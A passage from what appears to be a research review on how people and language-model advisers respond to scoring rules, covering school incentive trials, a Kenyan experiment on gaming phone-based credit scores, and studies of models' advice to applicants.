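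Fryer also asked older pupils how much of their homework they finished, whether they asked teachers for help and how hard they worked. The payments had no clear effect on an index of their answers, which changed by 0.042 among seventh graders in New York and by zero in Chicago, with standard errors of about 0.05. This evidence is weak because many pupils never returned the survey. In New York, the response rate was 58% in schools with payments and 27% in the others. According to school records, attendance may have risen a little in Chicago, but it fell slightly among New York's seventh graders.

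The Dallas average combines a rise in reading scores of 0.173 among pupils who took the test in English (standard error 0.069) with a fall of 0.118 among those who took it in Spanish (standard error 0.104). Pupils in the Spanish-language classes read more books, about 15 compared with 10, but about six of the 15 were in English. Fryer suggests that reading in English held back their academic Spanish, especially among the weakest readers. If so, the payments encouraged reading that lowered these pupils' test scores. He could not count the books that pupils read in schools without payments, so it is not known how much extra reading the payments caused.

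Fryer had drawn a stronger conclusion in the 2010 working paper of *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, where he wrote that paying for inputs raised achievement and paying for results did not. That version also included Washington, DC, where middle-school pupils could earn money for attendance, good behaviour and, in some schools, wearing a uniform or completing homework (Institute of Education Sciences, 2010). The 2011 article leaves Washington out, and its evidence that paying for inputs works comes only from the Dallas pupils who took the test in English.

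### Did the pupils know what to do?

Fryer's main explanation is that pupils did not know which actions would raise their scores. His researchers followed twelve pupils in New York and asked them after each test how they could earn more next time. All of them found this hard to answer. They talked about reading the test questions more carefully or checking their answers, and none mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help. Pupils were enthusiastic, though. When one school asked its pupils to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously to take the paid tests every day.

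In terms of the causal graph, these pupils named ways of working directly on the observed feature, their test score, rather than the unobserved activity that would have taught them something. If a pupil thinks studying won't raise her score, paying her for the score gives her no reason to study. But twelve interviews are not much evidence, and a pupil may know that homework helps without thinking of it when a researcher asks about a test.

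Other explanations fit the results too. Perhaps pupils knew they should study but could not make themselves do it for a reward several weeks away. Or perhaps studying works only with a good teacher or help at home. Fryer checked the role of teachers by comparing pupils in New York whose teachers had strong or weak records of raising scores. Among fourth graders, the payments raised maths scores by 0.135 with the stronger teachers and 0.046 with the weaker ones, but the pattern was reversed among seventh graders. Scores may also have depended too much on luck. The paid tests in New York adapted to each pupil's answers and could soon include material the class had not covered, which some pupils complained about.

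The payments may also have been too small for the work involved. The New York scheme paid fourth graders $5 for finishing a test and $25 for a perfect score, so each extra percentage point earned 20 cents. Fryer calculates that raising achievement by a quarter of a standard deviation would have earned a fourth grader there $13.66. The corresponding figure for Dallas was $13.81, so he doubts that the size of the rewards explains the difference between the cities. But in the models, the reward matters relative to the effort a pupil has to make, and $13.66 is very little for months of extra study, even if $2 may be good pay for reading a short book.

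Paying for results has worked elsewhere. Fryer cites a scholarship programme in Kenya that raised girls' scores by 0.19 standard deviations, and a programme in Ohio that raised maths scores by 0.13 standard deviations but had no significant effect on reading. So at least some pupils can find a way to improve when they are paid only for results.

In a later trial, reported in *Information, Non-Financial Incentives, and Student Achievement*, Fryer (2016) gave pupils in Oklahoma City free phones and sent them daily text messages about how education would affect their future. The messages changed what pupils believed but had no measurable effect on their effort, attendance or state test scores. This does not rule out his earlier explanation, because pupils can know that education leads to a better job without knowing how to do better on a test.

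### Paying for the work or for the test

Hirshleifer (2021), in *Incentives for Effort or Outputs?*, compared rewarding practice with rewarding test results in 45 classrooms in Mumbai and Pune. The pupils, in fourth to sixth grade, all used the same maths software on tablets, which gave them practice exercises and then a test. Some earned points for mastering the exercises, some for correct answers on the test, and a control group earned nothing. Pupils could exchange their points for toys and stationery worth up to about 200 rupees in each of two six-week units. A few days after the first test, they took a second one that earned no points.

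| Difference from control, in standard deviations | Points for the exercises | Points for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the exercises | 0.54 | No increase |
| Score on the first test | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Score on the second test | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The pupils who earned points for the test did no better on the exercises than the control group, even though the exercises were part of the lesson and pupils did not have to find time for them at home. For these pupils, the exercises were like training for the fire-service recruit, because doing them better earned nothing directly but would have helped with the test. The other group's results are good evidence of this link, since those pupils did more on the exercises and then scored higher on both tests.

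They must have raised their scores on the first test some other way, perhaps by paying more attention in lessons or just trying harder on the day. By the second test their advantage had fallen to 0.24, with a standard error of 0.17, which is consistent with their making an extra effort only while the reward lasted. The software recorded only what pupils did on the tablets, so we can't tell from this trial what else they did.

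Self-control explains part of the difference. Before the trial, Hirshleifer had pupils choose between smaller prizes soon and larger ones later. About 16% were present-biased, or less patient when they could have a prize immediately than when both prizes were at least a week away. Points for the exercises helped these pupils by 0.28 standard deviations more than they helped the others, while points for the test helped them no more than the others. But pupils without this bias also did much better with points for the exercises, so impatience cannot be the whole reason.

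The trial also tested whether pupils would learn from experience that the exercises raise scores. Seven classrooms earned points for the exercises in the first unit and for the test in the second. If they had learned this in the first unit, they should have done better in the second than the seven classrooms that earned points for the test both times. Hirshleifer found no clear difference. This is only weak evidence against Fryer's explanation, because the comparison involves few classrooms. Pupils may also have worked harder on the exercises without realising why their scores went up, especially as the rest of the class improved too.

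Paying for the exercises cost $0.32 per pupil for each gain of 0.1 standard deviations, about half the $0.60 it cost to pay for the test. The size of the gains partly reflects how closely the exercises matched the tests, which drew on the same pool of questions. Pupils paid for the exercises also saw their points add up as they worked and could spend them sooner, so the two schemes differed in more than what they paid for. About a quarter of pupils never took the second test, though the share was similar in all three groups.

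When a school pays for inputs, the school rather than its pupils needs to know what raises their scores, and it has to observe the inputs, as the software did in India. Burgess, Metcalfe and Sadoff (2021), in *Understanding the response to financial and non-financial incentives in education*, tested rewards for inputs in 63 schools in poor areas of England, with over 10,000 pupils in the year before their GCSEs, the national exams at age 16. In some schools, pupils could earn up to £320 over the year for attendance, good conduct, homework and classwork. In others, they could earn a place on a trip, for example to a theme park.

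On average, neither reward had much effect on exam results. Many pupils may already have been doing what the schools were paying for, since the average pupil in the cash group earned £211 of the possible £320. Burgess and colleagues also point out that better behaviour will not raise exam results much if the rewarded behaviour has little to do with them. It is hard to separate these explanations using the trial, because teachers reported the homework and classwork and knew that a good report would earn their pupils money. Also, only 18 of the 33 control schools supplied full records of behaviour.

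Burgess and colleagues used machine learning to predict which pupils would benefit most from the cash payments. In the half with the larger predicted gains, the payments raised maths and science results by about 0.15 standard deviations. In maths, the pupils with the largest predicted gains tended to have started with lower scores. Burgess and colleagues estimate that a programme limited to schools with many responsive pupils would raise those schools' average results by 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations.

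## Loan applicants in Kenya, survey participants and language models

The models in the earlier sections assume that people work out their best response to a published rule. Testing this assumption requires knowing how hard each change is for the people who make it. The school and health trials could not test it, because nobody had measured how hard it was for people to study or change their diet.

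### Paying people for how they use their phones

Some lenders in Kenya decide how much to lend applicants based on how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's formula and then took $30,000 from it in a day. Their experiment imitates this kind of lender. The paper first appeared in 2020 as *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

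Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid participants instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of their phone use. In some weeks, participants' pay did not depend on what they did, while in others the researchers paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random.

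In the final weeks (late 2019 and January 2020), the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants who used their phones like a particular kind of person, such as a high earner. Some participants knew only which kind of person to imitate. Others also saw the formula and had a calculator that showed what they would earn.

### What does another text message cost?

Björkegren and colleagues assume quadratic costs. If a participant earns *b* cents for each extra text, and sending *n* more texts than usual costs her *cn*²/2, her best response is *n* = *b*/*c*. The researchers know *b* because they set it, and they can measure *n* by comparing her paid weeks with her unpaid ones, so they can solve for *c*.

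The estimate of *c* is 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. An extra cent per text therefore leads to about 29 more texts a week, and an extra cent per call to only two more calls. Participants hardly responded to payments for longer average calls. Responses were roughly proportional to the payment rate, as quadratic costs imply, but people seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards. Participants also differed in ability, and someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change her phone use as someone at the 10th.

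This method infers how burdensome people find a behavior by assuming that they respond optimally, so a participant who misreads the offer and does nothing looks the same as one who finds texting a great burden. The experiment can therefore test whether responses to simple offers predict responses to more complicated rules, but not whether either response is optimal.

Changing one behaviour may also change another or make it easier to change, so the researchers recorded every behaviour while paying for one. They put the costs in a matrix *C*, which makes *C*⁻¹*b* the best response to a list of rates *b*. The off-diagonal entries of *C*⁻¹ show how paying for one behaviour affects the others.

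One of these effects closely resembles the fire-service recruit's training. Each extra cent per missed incoming call led to 0.7 more missed incoming calls and 4.2 more texts sent a week. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that participants were texting friends to ask them to call. If so, they put effort into texting, which had no weight in that week's rule, because it increased missed incoming calls, which did.

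This is weak evidence, though. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list costs for 64 behaviours, so there are over 4,000 possible effects of one behaviour on another. Only 5.4% of the estimated effects were statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. Because the estimates were imprecise, the researchers set them all to zero when designing their final rules.

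### A rule that expects people to respond

The ordinary rule in the experiment came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. It fits the payments to people's usual behaviour. The researchers' own rule fits them to the behaviour they expect once the rule is in force. It chooses a constant *a* and weights *b* that minimise the average of

(*y* − *a* − *b*·(*x* + *C*⁻¹*b*))²,

where *y* is the payment that suits the person's true characteristics and *x* is her usual behaviour.

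Adjusting the constant is not enough, as with the car insurer's base price, because some people change their behaviour more than others and the evaluator cannot tell a high earner from someone who is good at imitating one. The new rule therefore relies less on behaviour that is easy to change. In the formula for high earners, the deduction for each text sent fell from 0.40 shillings to 0.11, while the reward for each call made fell only from 0.63 to 0.54.

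The table gives the typical gap between what people were paid under the rules and what they should have been paid, measured as root mean squared error and averaged over all the characteristics.

| | Ordinary rule | Rule that anticipates responses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error if nobody responds | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Predicted error if people know the rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual error when the rule was secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
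| Actual error when people knew the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people knew the rules, the new rule's error was 11% smaller than the ordinary rule's (p = 0.021), based on about 1,250 weekly responses to the ordinary rule and 1,300 to the new one. When the rules were secret, the difference was 2% and could easily be due to chance. Compared with the secret ordinary rule, the error was 23% higher for the published ordinary rule and 9% higher for the published new rule. A lender that has to publish its formula would lose much less accuracy with the new rule, but both rules were more accurate when secret.

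The new rule's advantage for the high-earner formula alone was $0.19, which was not statistically significant. This formula gave people little reason to respond. By the researchers' cost estimates, a typical participant's best response to the ordinary version would have raised her pay by about five cents, compared with average pay of $3.34.

Participants who saw a formula usually changed their behaviour in the direction it rewarded. This was true of 75% of the estimated effects, compared with 39% when the formula was secret, although most of the estimates were imprecise. Participants who did not see the formula knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners, so they had to guess what high earners do with their phones, and they mostly guessed wrong.

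Even with the calculator, people exploited the ordinary rule much less than the model predicted. The rule's error reached only $4.64, rather than the predicted $7.78. Participants may have found a formula with several parts harder to follow than an offer for a single behaviour, or the 1,000-shilling limit on pay may have held them back. The model's prediction for the new rule was much closer.

The 11% advantage may also be larger than most lenders could expect. Björkegren and colleagues say they preferred to test characteristics for which the two rules differed substantially, which tend to be those where gaming does the most damage.

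A lender that cannot run such an experiment could ask people to guess how others would respond. The researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers, and the costs implied by their guesses correlated at 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule for identifying high earners based on the guesses achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs gave, but a similar rule for intelligence achieved none of it.

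### Ten hours to spend on an application

Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, removed uncertainty about how much effort each improvement takes by telling participants exactly what each hour would achieve. In September 2024 they asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative who was applying to college. Participants saw a bar chart of the weights an AI system gave to each part of the application, and divided ten hours among those parts. The first four hours on any part added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and each further hour added 1.

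| Parts of the application | Participants | Best answer | Number who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with similar weights | 27 | At most 6 hours on either | 21 |
| Four, with similar weights | 25 | At most 4 hours on any | 14 |
| Two, with unequal weights | 24 | 8 hours on the résumé, 2 on the cover letter | 5 |
| Four, with unequal weights | 24 | 8 hours on the interview, 2 on the résumé and cover letter | 1 |

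Two thirds of participants found a best answer when the weights were similar, but they could do so by dividing the hours equally. Only six of the 48 who saw unequal weights found the best answer, which was to spend 8 hours on the most important part. On average, the 48 gave that part 5.9 hours in the two-part version and 3.9 in the four-part version. In the four-part version, 18 of the 24 spent time on the LinkedIn profile, although any time spent on it was wasted.

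Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to people underestimating large weights and overestimating small ones. They also suggest that some participants may have wanted to improve every part. When the weights were similar, those who missed the best answer all spent too much time on the résumé, which started with the lowest score. Participants were also paid by the hour and were advising an imaginary relative, so they had little reason to work out the exact answer.

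The participants' mistakes were less harmful than they look from the hours alone. In the two-part version, 8 and 2 hours is the best answer only if the résumé has between two and five times the weight of the cover letter. With those weights, someone who divided the hours as the average participant did would achieve at least 90% of the possible gain.

The same tendency to spread effort could lead people to improve an unobserved feature more or less than the model predicts. With linear costs, a patient who tries a little of everything improves her diet more than predicted under the diabetes-only score, but less than predicted when the four conditions have equal weights.

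### When mistakes help the evaluator

People who misjudge the weights may stop short of the threshold, go further than they need to, or give up because they think they can't reach it. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that whether these mistakes help the evaluator by making gaming less damaging depends on who makes them.

Suppose 40 applicants fail only because they misjudge the weights. If 30 of them are unqualified, the evaluator avoids 30 bad acceptances and wrongly rejects 10 people. If 30 are qualified, it avoids 10 bad acceptances and wrongly rejects 30 people. In one of the paper's simulations, the evaluator does worse with biased applicants than with rational ones, even though it knows about the bias and adjusts its rule.

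In this model, nothing an applicant does can make her better qualified. When people can improve, their mistakes can also keep them from doing so. For example, a patient who underestimates how much diet affects her score may miss the threshold and stay less healthy than she could have been.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, consider an evaluator who wrongly expects everyone to respond rationally. They base their model on prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and exaggerate small chances. If applicants respond less than expected, the evaluator sets the threshold too high and rejects qualified people who did not try to game it. They call this "over-defense".

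They call the opposite mistake "under-defense" and illustrate it with applicants who go further past a linear threshold than they need to. But those applicants would have passed anyway. The harm comes from people the evaluator expected to stay where they were, such as those who overestimate their chances and make an effort that a rational person would not think worthwhile.

### Advice from language models

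Applicants who cannot work out a best response may ask a language model. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings and asked three OpenAI models how each applicant should divide her effort. The researchers told the models which features mattered but not their weights. They then compared the advice with the theoretical best response of an applicant who knows the rule and has quadratic costs. The study first appeared in January 2025, and a later version added GPT-5.

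| Average rise in score | Theoretical response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Income prediction | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The models' advice sometimes beat the theoretical response because the theoretical response stops adding effort when more is no longer worthwhile, and the advice did not always stop there. Like the survey participants, the models often spread effort more evenly than the theoretical response does. For the hiring score, the theoretical applicant worked almost entirely on computer skills, while GPT-5's advice also included a good deal of education. In the law-school setting, however, GPT-5's advice put nearly all the effort into the admissions test.

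Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable guide to how people who follow such advice will behave, but it fails badly for loans. The fitted rule happened to give higher scores to people with more real-estate loans and lower incomes, so the theory predicted that applicants would take on more of these loans and earn less. GPT-5 advised applicants who did not know the rule to take the conventional steps of reducing debt and earning more, which barely changed their scores. In a version of the simulation where a more complex model determined who was creditworthy, the same advice improved applicants' creditworthiness by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the theoretical response.

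The language models' advice to applicants for public assistance was to reduce their income. The study counts a lower income as an improvement in their qualifications, since poorer people are more likely to be eligible.

Newer models have done well at a related task in which they could read the rules. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked 20 models to explain why a system had denied a request. In one case, a family was denied public housing both because it was too wealthy and because it owned a suitable home. One small model mentioned only the family's wealth. The explanation was true, but a family that acted on it would be denied again because of the home.

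The study checked whether changing the facts an explanation cited could reverse the decision. When most of the denials had several separate reasons, the five most advanced models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 92% to 99% of the time. Denials with four or more reasons were harder, and six of the nine sets of results from models that reasoned before answering fell below 80% on them. Asking for every rule that applied helped the weaker models.

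Under a weighted score, an applicant gains something from working on any feature with a positive weight. But if any of several rules can disqualify her, fixing one problem gains her nothing until she has fixed the rest, so she can waste all her effort by following incomplete advice.

### A direct test

None of these studies included an unobserved cause that people could realistically work on. In the survey and in the simulations by Xie and colleagues, the evaluator observed every feature, and effort on one feature never changed another. The Kenyan rules had no data on people's incomes, which may well affect how many calls they make, but a ten-dollar reward from an app would not lead anyone to get a better-paid job. The pupils in Hirshleifer's study in India could have raised their test scores by doing unrewarded exercises, but nobody knew how burdensome those exercises were for them or what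 their best response was.

The central prediction is that people who understand a score will work on an unobserved feature whenever that is the way to raise the score that takes the least effort. No controlled experiment has yet tested this.

Researchers could test it online with the fire-service example. Each participant would start two points short of the threshold and win $3 for reaching it. Direct work on the result would cost 50 cents a unit, and passing this way would take two units, or $1. Training would add 0.4 points a unit, so passing that way would take five units. If training cost 15 cents a unit, the five units would cost 75 cents and the best response would be to train. At 25 cents a unit, they would cost $1.25 and the best response would be to work directly on the result. Participants would see the causal graph and all the prices.

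For a second group, the rule would give training a direct weight of 0.4, and training would have no effect on the result. Training would still add the same total to the score, so the theory predicts the same choices. If fewer people trained in the first group, where the rule gives training no direct weight, the difference would show how often people miss an incentive that works through training's effect on the result. A general tendency to spread effort should affect both groups alike. In a third group, training would add nothing to the score, which would show how many people train because it seems the right thing to do.

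With about 225 people in each group, the experiment would have a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 50% in the share who train. Researchers could also give current language models the same graph and prices and see whether the models recommend training.

Prices in an online game are easier to compare than real kinds of effort, so a second experiment should ask people to learn something. Participants could be paid for their scores on two vocabulary quizzes that cover the same words. They could either study the words, which would help with both quizzes, or solve tedious puzzles that reveal the answers to one quiz at a time. To recreate Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom, the researchers would first measure how many points an hour of each activity adds, then choose puzzles that earn participants more than studying when only one quiz counts, but not when both count equally. The software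 would record study time without rewarding it, and an unpaid quiz a week later would show who had learned the words.
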